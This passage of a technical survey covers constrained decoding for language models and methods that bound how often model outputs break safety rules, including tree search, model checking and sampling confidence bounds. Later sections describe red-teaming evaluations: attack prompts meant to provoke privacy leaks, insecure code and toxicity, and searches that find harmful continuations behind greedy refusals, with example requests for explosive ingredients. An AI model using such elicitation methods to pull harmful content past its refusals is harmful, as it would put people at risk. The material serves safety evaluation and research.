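| Rejection sampling | 1/P(valid) attempts on average | Zero |
| Adaptive sampling | Fewer attempts, especially if a few invalid texts are very likely | Zero if it continues until a valid text appears |
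| Markov chain Monte Carlo | One new text or ending per step | Shrinks towards zero with more steps |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | One generation per parallel draft | Shrinks towards zero with more drafts |
| Learned correction | At most 1.25 times that of masking | No proved bound |
| Hidden Markov model | About ten times that of masking in one test | Proved only relative to the auxiliary model |

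**Rejection sampling** draws complete texts from the unmodified model and discards invalid ones until a valid one appears. For the four-text model, this takes 11.2 attempts on average. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for test scripts for the database program SQLite. Only 2 of 500 samples followed the required grammar, so a valid script would take about 250 attempts. If every token has the same chance of an error, the expected number of attempts grows exponentially with length, as Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) note in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*. At an error rate of 1% per token, a valid text of 1,000 tokens takes about 23,000 attempts.

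**Adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures** (ASAp), which Kanghee Park and others proposed in 2024, removes the probability of each invalid text it draws from the model and rescales the rest. If the four-text model first draws AY, ASAp subtracts 0.891, and the chance that the next attempt is valid rises from 8.9% to 82%. The relative odds of the valid texts never change, so the first valid text follows the target exactly. The method is slow when the invalid probability is spread over many texts, because it finds them one by one. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues report that it can take thousands of samples to start converging. On the SQLite task, 100 samples from ASAp were further from the target than masked samples.

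Melcer and colleagues try to save work by keeping part of a failed text instead of starting again. In one test with a simulated model, the KL divergence from the target was 0.38 for masking, 0.15 for their method and 0.001 for ASAp. AdapTrack also backtracks. In the PyTorch example, once it detects that `matrix_rank` is forbidden, it lowers the probability of starting with `matrix` from 60.46% to 0.55%. It therefore has a 0.91% chance (0.55/60.46) of keeping the token it has already written, and otherwise picks a different one. On a test set designed to provoke such mistakes, its function-name accuracy was up to 4.6 times that of masking. On a general programming benchmark, the largest relative gain was 7.84%.

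**Markov chain Monte Carlo** starts from a masked text and repeatedly proposes changes to it. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues cut the current text at a random point and let the masked decoder write a new ending. They then accept or reject the result according to how likely the two texts are under the original model and how likely the masked decoder is to propose each of them. In the simplest version, which always rewrites the whole text, the acceptance rule for the four-text model works out as follows:

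- From AX, the chain accepts every proposal to move to BX.
- From BX, it accepts a proposal to move to AX only once in 80 times, because masking inflates AX 80 times as much as BX.

The probability of BX rises from 0.1 to 0.65 after ten steps and to 0.89 after forty, close to the target of 0.899. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the distance to the target never increases and tends to zero, but their theorem doesn't determine how many steps a task needs. In their benchmarks, ten steps of the simplest version reduced the measured KL divergence about fivefold compared with masking. They also used the texts as starting inputs for a program that searches software for bugs. On SQLite, the search executed 33.7% of the code's branches when it started from the best version's texts, compared with 28.3% for masked texts. Kim and colleagues found that a similar chain converged very slowly in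 their experiments, so the number of steps probably depends heavily on the task.

**Sequential Monte Carlo** writes many drafts in parallel and gives each a weight. Suppose that of 1,000 masked drafts from the four-text model, 900 start with A and 100 with B. At the second step, each draft's weight is the allowed probability, which is 0.01 after A and 0.8 after B. The A drafts then have a total weight of 9 and the B drafts 80, which gives the target's 10.1% and 89.9%. With only ten drafts, there is a 35% chance that none starts with B, and the method then always returns AX. Ahmed and colleagues add that the number of drafts needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. After a few steps, a handful of drafts may have almost all the weight. Copying the heavy drafts and dropping the others fixes this, but leaves less variety.

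### Estimating future validity

A decoder can also estimate h directly and multiply the masked probabilities by it. When the valid texts are few enough to list, it can compute h exactly. Nie and colleagues did this for JSON formats with up to 2,000 valid texts and reduced the distance to zero, apart from rounding error.

For larger sets, Nie and colleagues prove that if every estimate of h is within δ of the true value, the next-token distribution is within δ/(m − δ) of the target, where m is the average of h under masking. In the four-text model, m is 0.089 at the first step. A decoder that estimates h by sampling continuations and counting the valid ones would need about 28,000 continuations per candidate token to bring the bound down to 0.1. Each tenfold drop in m increases this number a hundredfold.

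Much rougher estimates can work well in practice. On bracket strings from a small test model, sampling eight continuations per candidate reduced the distance from 0.418 to 0.018, although the largest error was 0.565 and the bound was vacuous. This took about 86 network evaluations per token. A shortcut that looks only one token ahead needs no extra evaluations, but it reduced the distance only to 0.359 and increased it for some JSON formats.

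Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model to predict h. Their system, SHIM, uses the candidate token and the position in the grammar, which the masking program already tracks, as inputs. For each grammar, they draw 1,000 unconstrained texts and label each as valid or invalid. Averaged over bit-vector formulas and database queries, SHIM reduced the KL divergence from the target to between a fifth and a quarter of masking's. This training probably works less well for rules that the language model rarely follows. At the SQLite scripts' 0.4% success rate, 1,000 samples would include only about four valid texts.

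A hidden Markov model is a simpler statistical model of text with a limited number of internal states. Summing probabilities over these states instead of over all texts makes an approximate h computable. Sun and Meel use this idea in NFA-LM, with a 128-state model trained on samples from each language model. Their bound on the accumulated per-token errors doesn't cover the difference between the hidden Markov model and the language model.

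In a test of 500 pattern constraints on two small language models, NFA-LM and the masking engine XGrammar satisfied all 500, taking about 28 and 3 seconds per text, respectively. Ctrl-G, an earlier method that computes the hidden Markov model's probabilities exactly, finished fewer than half within the 256-second limit. A language model graded the texts from 1 to 4, giving NFA-LM an average of about 2.5 and XGrammar about 1.8. One task required a keyword on both sides of the word "and". XGrammar produced a good sentence about an actress who curls her hair, then repeated "end" 46 times and added "and uses" to meet the requirement. NFA-LM put the same keyword into a normal clause.

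No automaton is available for a rule that a trained classifier judges, such as politeness. Ahmed and colleagues estimate h from a sampled continuation and a linear approximation of the classifier around it. They report that the texts satisfy the constraint with probability above 95%, but they measured this rate and do not guarantee it.

### Drafting before constraining

Reddy and colleagues make the allowed tokens more likely instead of estimating h. In their method, the model first answers without the mask, as in the two-call approach that Lee and colleagues tested. The method then adds this draft to the prompt and generates the final answer under the mask. With the solution already in the prompt, the model gives more probability to the required format, so α is closer to 1 at each step.

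In one example, the task was to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only the final answer in JSON. The masked model answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. With a draft, it gave the correct answer, 14. Across six models and four sets of mathematics and logic problems, the share of answers that were correct and in the required format rose from 32.9% to 43.5%. Some of the smallest models gained the most. One with 1 billion parameters went from 15.2% to 39.0% on grade-school mathematics.

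Reddy and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy under masking to rescaling when α is low. To separate the effect of the mask from that of the prompt, they gave models the same format instructions with and without a mask. On 500 competition problems, the mask lowered accuracy by 9 to 28 percentage points. But an answer-only format also leaves no room for working, and the experiment doesn't separate this cause from rescaling. Letting the model write a draft before the mask applies would fix both problems.

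The method guarantees a valid final answer, but the answer's distribution is a mixture of masked distributions, one for each possible draft, rather than the target above. The method can also generate several drafts and keep the answer whose α values have the largest product, which changes the distribution further.

### Why no efficient method works in general

Several theorems show that in some cases no decoder can feasibly condition exactly on a constraint. Under standard assumptions about hard computational problems, Lin and others showed in 2021 that models which compute each next-token probability efficiently cannot represent every distribution whose texts are easy to score.

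Kim and colleagues adapted this to conditioning. They prove that, unless P = NP, there is an efficient language model and an efficient checker for which no efficient language model has the conditioned distribution. In the proof, the original model writes a puzzle from a class of hard problems and then a proposed solution, and the checker accepts only correct solutions. The conditioned distribution gives a puzzle positive probability only if it can be solved. An efficient model with this distribution would therefore give an efficient way to decide which puzzles have solutions, which is impossible unless P = NP.

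In response, Kim and colleagues propose GUARD, which trains a second model to imitate the target and then uses rejection sampling to discard that model's invalid texts. They prove that the KL divergence of the target from the trained model equals the remaining error after filtering plus −ln(acceptance rate). For example, if the divergence is 0.8 nats and half of the texts are accepted, the remaining error is 0.8 − 0.69, or about 0.11 nats. Reducing this divergence through training therefore puts a tighter limit on both the remaining error and the number of attempts.

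Computing the mask is also hard in the puzzle example, but Nie and colleagues prove that computing h exactly is hard for context-free grammars, where masks can be computed efficiently. Even if the language model draws every symbol at random with equal probability, h is proportional to the number of valid strings that start with a given symbol. Counting these strings is #P-hard, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. Efficient approximate counting is possible in theory, but Sun and Meel note that the best known running time grows with the 57th power of the text's length.

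Nie and colleagues also prove that speculative decoding with masks cannot sample from the conditioned distribution when it differs from the masked distribution. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and a large one accepts or replaces them, using an acceptance test that guarantees the output follows the large model's distribution exactly. If the software applies a mask to both models, the output follows the masked distribution instead. In 33 test settings, the samples were within 0.007 of the masked distribution. The theorem applies only to decoders that use nothing about the rule except the current mask. A decoder that tests drafts against probabilities weighted by h does sample from the conditioned distribution, but it needs h.

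In October 2026, Arnon and colleagues gave an exact condition for when an efficient left-to-right generator can come close to a distribution. Their condition covers more generators than the 2021 result because each step only has to draw a token, not compute its probability. It compares the true uncertainty about the next token, given the text so far, with how uncertain the token looks to every efficient algorithm. If the text is a large number followed by its prime factors, the true uncertainty about the factors is zero, but they look random to anyone who can't factor the number. An efficient generator without private memory can come close to the distribution exactly when the gap between the two measures, summed over the text, is small. The earlier work they build on contains a less formal version of this equivalence, and their proof extends it to generators with a few bits of private memory.

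The condition also applies to conditioned distributions. If a model writes a random number and then a random list of factors, conditioning on a correct list produces this hard case, and training cannot change that. These theorems show only that hard cases exist, not that a particular everyday format is hard.

### What this means for safety claims

A correct mask guarantees that every finished text is valid, but it guarantees nothing about which valid texts are likely. Suppose an AI agent may call a tool named `delete_account`, and its developers have removed `delete_draft`. A user asks it to discard a draft, and the model starts to write the name of the missing tool. The mask allows `delete_` because the other tool's name begins the same way, but then it allows only `account`. The model ends up making a valid call that it would almost never have made without the mask.

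Conditioning raises the probability of a rare harm by at most a fixed factor, 1/P(valid). If the unmodified model writes a text from some set E of harmful but valid texts with probability P(E), the conditioned model does so with probability at most P(E)/P(valid). For a harm with probability one in a million and a rule that half of the model's texts satisfy, this is two in a million. Masking has no such fixed factor, and the increase for `matrix_power` was almost 300-fold.

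Conditioning isn't necessarily safer than masking, though. In the earlier examples, BX is the unsafe text, and under the rule that texts must end in X, conditioning produces it 90% of the time and masking only 10%. Conditioning preserves the model's relative probabilities for valid texts, even when the harmful ones are more likely.

Masking and conditioning produce similar distributions when violations are rare. Both give every valid text at least its original probability, so the two distributions overlap by at least P(valid), and the total variation distance between them is at most 1 − P(valid). If the unmodified model leaks a password in 0.1% of responses, a mask that blocks exactly those leaks gives a distribution within 0.001 of the conditioned one. Rejection sampling is also practical in this case, taking about 1.001 attempts on average, as long as the software withholds each response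 until the check is complete. Masking can distort the distribution much more when the model would usually break the rule, as with many strict formats.

Masking software can also limit the distortion. It computes α at every step, so it can keep a running product of these values and return no answer if the product falls below 1/c. By the formula for masking, every text it returns is then at most c times as likely as under the unmodified model. With c = 100, this rule would have blocked `matrix_power`, whose product is about 0.0035. A smaller c gives a stronger guarantee but leaves more requests unanswered. With c = 50, the software would block AX in the four-text model, leaving 90% of requests unanswered.

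## Sound bounds from searching the tree of continuations

For a given prompt, the probability that a response breaks a rule is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that break it, and there are usually too many to add up. A program can instead examine only some responses, by running the network on the likeliest prefixes and using the checker to judge each completed response. The unexamined responses could all follow the rule or all break it, and these two extremes give an interval that contains the true probability.

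### Three forward passes

Wadhwa and colleagues' system, BEAVER, searches this way. Before the search starts, the probability of a safe text could be anything from 0 to 1. In the four-text model, a complete search takes three forward passes.

| Forward pass on | Texts it completes | Unresolved probability | Probability of a safe text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The empty text | None | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| A | AX (0.009, safe) and AY (0.891, safe) | 0.1 | 0.9 to 1 |
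| B | BX (0.08, unsafe) and BY (0.02, safe) | 0 | Exactly 0.92 |

At every point, the two ends of the interval are

lower bound = total probability of the finished texts that the checker accepted

upper bound = lower bound + unresolved probability

Every possible response either already has a verdict or begins with exactly one of the unexamined prefixes. If generation ends with probability one, the responses that begin with a prefix have the same total probability as the prefix itself. The lower bound is exact if the checker would reject all the responses that don't yet have a verdict, and the upper bound is exact if it would accept them all, so the true probability always lies between the two. A user can therefore stop the search early and still have a valid result. The interval never widens as the search continues, because a forward pass only divides a prefix's probability among its continuations.

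Random sampling can also produce sound bounds. A program draws complete responses, computes the probability of each from the product formula, and adds up the probabilities of the distinct responses. Drawing the same response again does not tighten the bounds. In the four-text model, AX turns up once in 111 draws on average, so closing the interval this way would usually take more than 200 forward passes.

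### Which prefix comes next

BEAVER repeatedly expands the most probable unresolved prefix until no unresolved prefix has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that starts from the empty text and expands one prefix per forward pass can reach this state in fewer passes.

The proof is based on counting the unfinished prefixes whose probability exceeds ε. Any method must expand all of them, because leaving even one unexpanded would violate the stopping condition. A prefix is at least as probable as any text that begins with it, so a search that always expands the most probable prefix reaches these prefixes in descending order of probability and expands no others. The count depends only on the model, the prompt and ε, not on the checker's rule.

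The tolerance limits the probability of each unresolved prefix separately, so their total can be large. In an example by Wadhwa and colleagues, a small model writes a shell command in response to a request to list files, and the checker rejects commands that delete files, change permissions or read the password file. With ε = 0.08, BEAVER stops after eight passes with an interval from 0.58 to 0.91. The unresolved probability of 0.33 is spread over prefixes and texts with a probability of at most 0.08 each.

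If a violation is permanent, the checker can reject a prefix before the text is finished. In the same example, rejecting a command as soon as the word `rm` or `chmod` appears saves three of the eight passes and lowers the upper bound to 0.83. The first version of BEAVER, from December 2025, required violations to be permanent. The latest version, from November 2026, accepts any deterministic checker of finished texts and uses early rejection only as a shortcut.

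The theorem also doesn't guarantee that this order gives the narrowest interval for a given number of passes. Suppose a response starts with C (probability 0.6) or D (probability 0.4). After C the text continues in one fixed way for 30 tokens, and after D it ends at once. BEAVER follows the whole path after C before it expands D, although a single pass on D would resolve 40% of the probability. With only ten passes, starting with D would give a narrower interval.

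Experiments with other search orders fit this distinction. Choosing prefixes at random in proportion to their probability took 1.4 to 2.4 times as many passes, and a rule that favours branches where violations have already been found took 1.3 to 1.7 times as many. Neither changed the number of prompts with a proven high risk by more than two in 300. But when the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B completed code, the rule favouring branches with violations proved 73 prompts safe instead of 54, using 30% more passes.

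### Results on five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, with 300 prompts for each task. Every prompt included instructions meant to provoke a violation, such as a request for rude language, so the results describe models under attack rather than in ordinary use. The tasks were:

- **Privacy.** The model sees five names with email addresses and then a sixth name. The checker rejects a response that contains any of 3,294 real addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron.
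- **Code.** The model continues a C or C++ program just before a line that a benchmark labels insecure. The checker looks for known insecure patterns.
- **Toxicity.** The model finishes a provocative sentence. The checker rejects a response if a trained classifier gives any of its prefixes a toxicity score of at least 0.5.

A prompt counts as risky if the upper bound on the chance of an acceptable response is below 90%, and as safe if the lower bound is above 90%. Otherwise it stays open. The table adds up the verdicts for all five models, 1,500 per task.

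| Task | Longest response | Risky | Safe | Open | Forward passes per prompt | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 16 tokens | 768 | 641 | 91 | 19 | 3.5 seconds |
| Code | 32 tokens | 592 | 214 | 694 | 1,139 | 133 seconds |
| Toxicity | 32 tokens | 969 | 218 | 313 | 538 | 123 seconds |

The times are for 32 prompts running at once, and the whole set of 300 takes less than 25 minutes on one GPU (two for the largest model). On the code task, BEAVER spends 90% of the time running the neural network. On the toxicity task, the classifier takes 73% of the time because it has to run on every prefix in the tree.

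The baseline was the sampling verifier described above, which adds up the probabilities of distinct sampled responses. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On code, it proved 1.2 times as many prompts risky. On privacy, the two methods gave nearly identical verdicts, but sampling needed 13 times as many passes because it kept drawing the same few addresses.

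The large advantage on toxicity probably comes from the number of ways to be rude. Each full sentence has a tiny probability, so sampling resolves almost nothing, whereas one rejected prefix covers every sentence that begins with it. For the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3, the average upper bound on the chance of an acceptable response was 0.32 with BEAVER and 0.95 with sampling. (A statistical estimate from the same samples would be much tighter, but it can be wrong with a small probability.)

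Models ranked differently on different tasks. On toxicity, Qwen3-4B had the fewest risky prompts, 54 of 300, compared with 281 for Gemma 3. On code, the two were close, with 103 and 117.

### Why danger is easier to prove than safety

To prove a prompt risky, the search has to find rejected texts with a total probability of just over 10%. To prove it safe, it has to find accepted texts with a total of over 90%. Early rejection helps only with the first task, since a prefix that is still acceptable can go wrong later. A harmless response also has many possible wordings, most of them below the tolerance. (A search by Nazeri and colleagues adds up only violations, so it can never prove a prompt safe.)

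With a smaller tolerance, the search settles more prompts but takes much more computation. The table shows Wadhwa and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B. The gap is the average distance between the two bounds.

| Task | Tolerance | Forward passes per prompt | Average gap | Open prompts of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.01 | 219 | 0.39 | 176 |
| Code | 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.25 | 143 |
| Code | 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.15 | 99 |
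| Toxicity | 0.01 | 82 | 0.27 | 118 |
| Toxicity | 0.001 | 561 | 0.22 | 103 |
| Toxicity | 0.0001 | 4,068 | 0.18 | 95 |

Each tenfold reduction takes five to seven times as many passes but shrinks the gap on toxicity by only about a fifth. At that rate, halving the gap would take roughly 300 times as many passes.

A threshold of 90% is also lenient, since a model that leaks an email address in 9% of its responses counts as safe. Most deployments would need proof that violations are far rarer, which the search is poorly suited to provide. To keep the tree small, BEAVER follows at most 500 possible next tokens after each prefix, drops the least likely 1% of the next-token probability, and adds whatever it drops to the upper bound. These cuts leave an average of 2.4% of the probability unresolved on code and 1.8% on toxicity. With that much unresolved, the search cannot prove that violations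 occur in fewer than 1% of responses, even if it never finds one. Cutting less would reduce this loss but enlarge the tree.

The guarantees apply to the probabilities the server returned during the search. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated a run with a larger budget, the number of prompts in each category changed by up to two, which they attribute partly to small variations in those probabilities.

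### Cutting the tree in advance

LLMChecker, a tool by Gross and colleagues, fixes the shape of the tree before the search begins. After each prefix, it follows at most k tokens, taking the most likely first and stopping once their total probability reaches α. All other tokens lead to a single state where the text stops. The tool then passes the resulting Markov chain to a standard model checker, which evaluates a PCTL formula exactly.

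The answer is exact for the truncated chain but usually only a one-sided bound for the language model itself. In the four-text model with α = 0.9, the tree keeps only A and then Y, so it contains a single text, AY, with probability 0.891. The search gives a probability of 0 for the unsafe text, where the true value is 0.08, and 0.891 for texts that end in Y, where the true value is 0.911. Both answers are too low because the discarded branches can only add to the total.

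This holds under two conditions. First, including the discarded branches must only be able to raise the property's probability, as with "the text eventually becomes unsafe". For a formula such as "every prefix is easy to read", the direction of the error depends on the value the tool assigns to the discarded state. Second, the tool must not rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In the example, rescaling would turn 0.891 into 1, above the true 0.911. LLMChecker does not rescale.

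Rescaling is correct if the deployed decoder truncates the distribution the same way. Under top-p sampling at 0.9, the four-text model always writes AY. A search of the truncated and rescaled tree is then exact for the text users see.

For a model that samples from its full distribution, the unexamined part can be large. After the words "The player won because", Gross and colleagues found a 3.65% chance that Mistral-7B leans towards male terms within five tokens. With α = 0.8, the tree is only guaranteed to contain 0.8^5, or about 33%, of the probability. If all of the remaining 67% also leaned towards male terms, the true figure would be about 71%, and it could be higher still if the cap of 15 tokens removed more. This search produced 255,085 states and took about 13 hours.

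The same problem affects comparisons between models. For the opening of *Lolita*, the search found that the 7-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma continues with text close to the original at least 33% of the time, and the 2-billion-parameter version at least 6% of the time. With α = 0.9 over five tokens, up to 41% of the probability may be missing from each tree, or more if the cap of five tokens applied. The intervals then run from 33% to 74% and from 6% to 47%. Because they overlap, the search doesn't prove that the larger model copies more, though it probably does.

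### Harm behind a refusal

A lower bound is enough to show that a model is less safe than its greedy answers suggest. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) gave four open models the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench, a public test set, without disguising them. With greedy decoding, no model gave a harmful answer.

They then searched the other continuations using LLMChecker's cutting rule. Their program evaluates all prefixes of the same length together, so a tree eight tokens deep takes eight rounds of computation. A language model judges whether the text at the end of each branch is harmful, and the program adds up the probabilities of the harmful branches.

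| Model | Harmful greedy responses | Harmful probability found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 |

Mistral-7B's result means a user who samples its answers has a substantial chance of getting one that begins harmfully. Kapoor and colleagues assign all discarded probability to an "unknown" state and don't rescale the rest, so 0.211 is a lower bound on what their judge would find in the full tree.

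The small values for the other three models are much weaker evidence. The stated settings, α = 0.99 and eight tokens, would guarantee that the tree contains at least 92% of the probability. But the program follows at most two tokens after each prefix, so the guarantee fails whenever those two tokens have less than 99% of the probability between them. This is likely to happen often, especially at the start of a response. The search therefore doesn't prove that Llama-3.1-8B is safer than Mistral-7B, or that Llama's harmful probability is near 0.002.

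The judge also reads only the first eight tokens. A response that opens by promising to help may turn out to be useless or harmless, and one that opens with a refusal may later comply. The bound is sound for the judge's verdicts on the openings, but extending it to whole responses requires assuming that the openings predict the rest.

### Adding the lost probability back

A truncated tree gives bounds on both sides if the program keeps track of what it cut. Spieker and colleagues do this for small transformers. Their program follows every token with a probability of at least 0.5%, gives up on a path once its total probability falls below 0.01%, and stops after 20 tokens. It sorts the discarded probability into three groups: unlikely branches, texts that reached the length limit, and texts that already break the required format. For any property that only finished, well-formed texts can have,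 they prove that

probability found ≤ true probability ≤ probability found + unlikely branches + texts at the length limit

Texts with a broken format don't appear on the right, because no continuation can repair them.

This interval describes the manufacturing planner trained on 15% of the data more precisely. The unlikely branches in the formula are the ones its greedy plans don't show, and they hold 9.3% of the probability on average. The model therefore writes a complete, well-formed plan at least 90.7% of the time, and the rest is unresolved.

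For a guarantee about the order of the manufacturing steps, the 9.3% is counted against the model. With the version trained on 15% of the data, the search proved that the probability of a correctly ordered plan is at least 0.9 for 57.6% of the test parts. This share was 97.1% for a version trained on 30% of the data and 100% for one trained on half. Because the calculation uses lower bounds, the true shares are at least this high.

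For planners trained on at least 10% of the training data, the search found no plan with its steps in the wrong order for any test part, but this doesn't show that they never write one. With 15% of the data, the average probability of a badly ordered plan could still be anywhere from 0 to 9.3%.

To narrow the interval, the program can restore some of the branches it cut. It multiplies the probability of reaching each prefix by the probability of the discarded token, restores the five branches with the largest products, and recomputes the bounds. This is similar to BEAVER's rule, but applied after a rough first search. Spieker and colleagues ran five rounds on 50 parts per version. The median unresolved probability fell from 9.0% to 6.7% for the 15% version, but only from 92.9% to 91.9% for the version trained on 1% of the data, whose probability is spread over many more plans.

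Lowering the threshold still leaves some probability unresolved. For the planner trained on 70% of the data, Spieker and colleagues reduced the per-token threshold from 0.5% to 0.01%, but the proven lower bound on the probability of a valid plan rose only from 97.5% to 98.1%. Most of the remaining probability was in branches that the search skipped because each was too unlikely.

The method is much harder to apply to a second model, which writes molecules in a chemical text notation. Its vocabulary has about 2,700 tokens, while the planner's has 53. Its trees averaged 13,150 states, compared with about 16 for a well-trained planner, and each prompt took about nine minutes.

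The checker for this model was a chemistry program that decides whether a text describes a possible molecule. The search found at least one valid molecule for 90 of 200 prompts. For those 90, finished texts made up 24.8% of the probability on average, including 8.4% for valid molecules. Up to three quarters of the probability remained open, so the true chance of a valid molecule could be anywhere between 8.4% and about 84%. For the other 110 prompts, the search found no valid molecule, but the model may still write some.

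### How the cost grows with length

All these experiments used texts of at most 32 tokens. If a search keeps a share α of the next-token probability after every prefix, it is guaranteed to keep at least α^L of the total probability after L tokens. Keeping 99% at each step therefore guarantees only 0.004% of the total over 1,000 tokens.

The number of likely texts also grows exponentially with length. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this growth with the branching factor, which is e raised to the average entropy per token. Entropy is the expected surprisal, so a distribution spread evenly over B tokens has entropy ln B and branching factor B. A model with branching factor B that writes N tokens is about as unpredictable as one that chooses evenly among B^N texts.

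| Length in tokens | Guaranteed share with α = 0.9 | With α = 0.99 | With α = 0.999 | Effective number of texts with B = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43% | 92% | 99% | 4 |
| 32 | 3.4% | 72% | 97% | 340 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 83 million |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10^−44 % | 0.004% | 37% | 10^79 |

Training a model to be a helpful assistant makes the search easier. Yang and colleagues compared raw and assistant versions of Meta's Llama models and found that this training reduces the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and can reduce it from 12 to 1.2 at the first positions of a response. In most of their tests, the branching factor also declined as the text went on, although unexpected text in the prefix can raise it again. They measured it under top-p sampling at 0.9, so the full distribution, which BEAVER searches, has more branches.

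A fixed tolerance ε keeps the search finite at any length, because prefixes of the same length exclude one another and fewer than 1/ε of them can have a probability above ε. Searching texts of up to L tokens therefore takes fewer than L/ε passes, or one million for 1,000 tokens and a tolerance of 0.001. But the search can end with nearly all of the probability unresolved. At a branching factor of 1.2, a typical prefix's probability falls below 0.001 after about 38 tokens, and the search does not extend it further. At a factor of 1.05, this happens after about 142 tokens.

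The first 32 tokens have the same distribution whether or not the model goes on writing, so if more than 10% of responses contain a permanent violation by then, more than 10% of longer responses will too. A proof that 32-token responses are safe doesn't extend to longer ones, because a violation may come at token 33. To prove that fewer than one in a million 1,000-token responses leak a password, a search would have to leave less than a millionth of the probability unresolved, and that would require following more texts than any computer could list.

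## Estimating failure probabilities from samples

A search has to list the likely texts, and there are too many of them when responses are long. A tester can instead sample responses by running the model n times on the same prompt, with fresh random draws each time, and count those that the checker rejects. The number of runs needed depends on how rare failures are, not on the length of the responses or the number of possible texts. The conclusion can be wrong, with a probability that the tester chooses in advance.

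### What a clean sample proves

Suppose 1,000 responses contain no failure. The failure rate p may still be positive, because a model with rate p gives n clean responses in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

since −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. At any higher rate, a clean sample would turn up less than 5% of the time. The tester therefore reports with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3/n, or 0.3% here. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and warns that zero observed events don't show that a treatment is harmless.

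The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, can be used with any number of observed failures. Its upper end is the failure rate at which there is a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer, and its lower end is the rate at which there is a 2.5% chance of seeing that number or more.

| Failures among 1,000 responses | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.37% |
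| 1 | 0.0025% to 0.56% |
| 4 | 0.11% to 1.02% |
| 10 | 0.48% to 1.83% |

With no failures, the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n, because the interval allows only 2.5% error at each end.

Showing that failures occur in fewer than one in a million responses takes about three million sampled responses without a failure. At 1,000 tokens each, that is three billion tokens for a single prompt. The model's true failure rate also has to be well below one in a million for the test to be likely to pass. If the true rate is one in two million, three million responses will all be free of failures only 22% of the time. To pass the test 95% of the time, the model needs a failure rate of about 1.7 in 100 million.

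A confidence statement is weaker than a sound bound. In the four-text model, the unsafe text BX has probability 8%. A tester who draws 36 responses sees no BX with probability 0.92^36, or 4.97%, and then reports a rate of at most 7.98%, which is false. Nothing in the data reveals the mistake. A complete search, by contrast, returns 8% every time. (The sampling verifier that Wadhwa and colleagues compared with BEAVER also gives sound bounds.)

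The method gives a true statement at least 95% of the time, so a developer who tests 1,000 prompts this way should expect up to 50 false statements. By the union bound, all 1,000 statements hold together with 95% confidence if each has at most a 0.005% chance of being false. This raises the bound for n samples with no failures from 3/n to 9.9/n.

### Stopping when the result looks good

These confidence levels assume that the tester fixes the sample size in advance. Suppose a tester wants to show that the unsafe rate of the four-text model is below 8%. Either 36 responses with no failures or 58 responses with one failure would be enough, and each rule on its own is wrong at most 5% of the time. But if the tester stops at 36 when all are safe and continues to 58 when exactly one is unsafe, the error rate can reach 7.5%, because the tester also accepts runs with one failure among the first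 36 and none among the next 22.

Each further look at the data raises the chance of error. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) cites a theoretical result that a tester who repeats a standard significance test as data accumulate, until it gives a favourable result, will eventually get one with probability 1, even if the claim is false. In the paper's simulations with 10,000 observations, the error rate was more than twice the intended rate.

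One remedy is to divide the 5% among the looks. A tester could look after 1,000 responses, 2,000, 4,000 and so on, and allow look number j an error probability of 5%/(j(j + 1)). These shares never add up to more than 5%, so the tester can stop at any look. Showing that the failure rate is at most about one in a million then takes about eight million responses without a failure, instead of three million.

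*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a more refined tool, the confidence sequence, for testers who monitor results as they arrive. This is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value with a stated probability. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a confidence sequence for the share of hallucinated answers to a prompt, and draws answers until the interval lies entirely above or below a chosen limit. The width of its intervals depends only on the sample size. After 1,000 answers, the interval extends about 5.5 percentage points either side of the observed rate, so the method suits a limit of 10% much better than one of 0.1%.

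### A guided search for harmful texts

Nazeri and colleagues show how much sampling results depend on the decoder. Using the same model and prompt, they found no harmful responses at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. The lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval at 0.7 was therefore zero, so sampling at that temperature could not show that the model ever gives a harmful answer.

Their alternative searches the tree of continuations and adds up true path probabilities. It first subtracts the network's average activations on 64 harmless example responses from its average activations on 64 harmful ones. The difference is a direction in activation space that tends to correlate with harmful text. The program scores a prefix higher if the prefix is likely and its activations point in this direction. It repeatedly extends the highest-scoring prefix with each of its 10 or 20 most likely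 next tokens. When the checker rejects a prefix, the program adds its probability to a running total and stops extending it.

The total is a sound lower bound, like BEAVER's, even if the direction is inaccurate, because the direction only determines where the program searches. The table shows five of the results, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens each for sampling and the search.

| Model and request | Temperature | Harmful share of samples | Clopper–Pearson interval | Sound lower bound |
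|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive for authorised use | 1.0 | 0 | 0 to 26% | 2 × 10^−14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ingredients for a bomb | 0.8 | 0 | 0 to 4.9% | 6 × 10^−7 |
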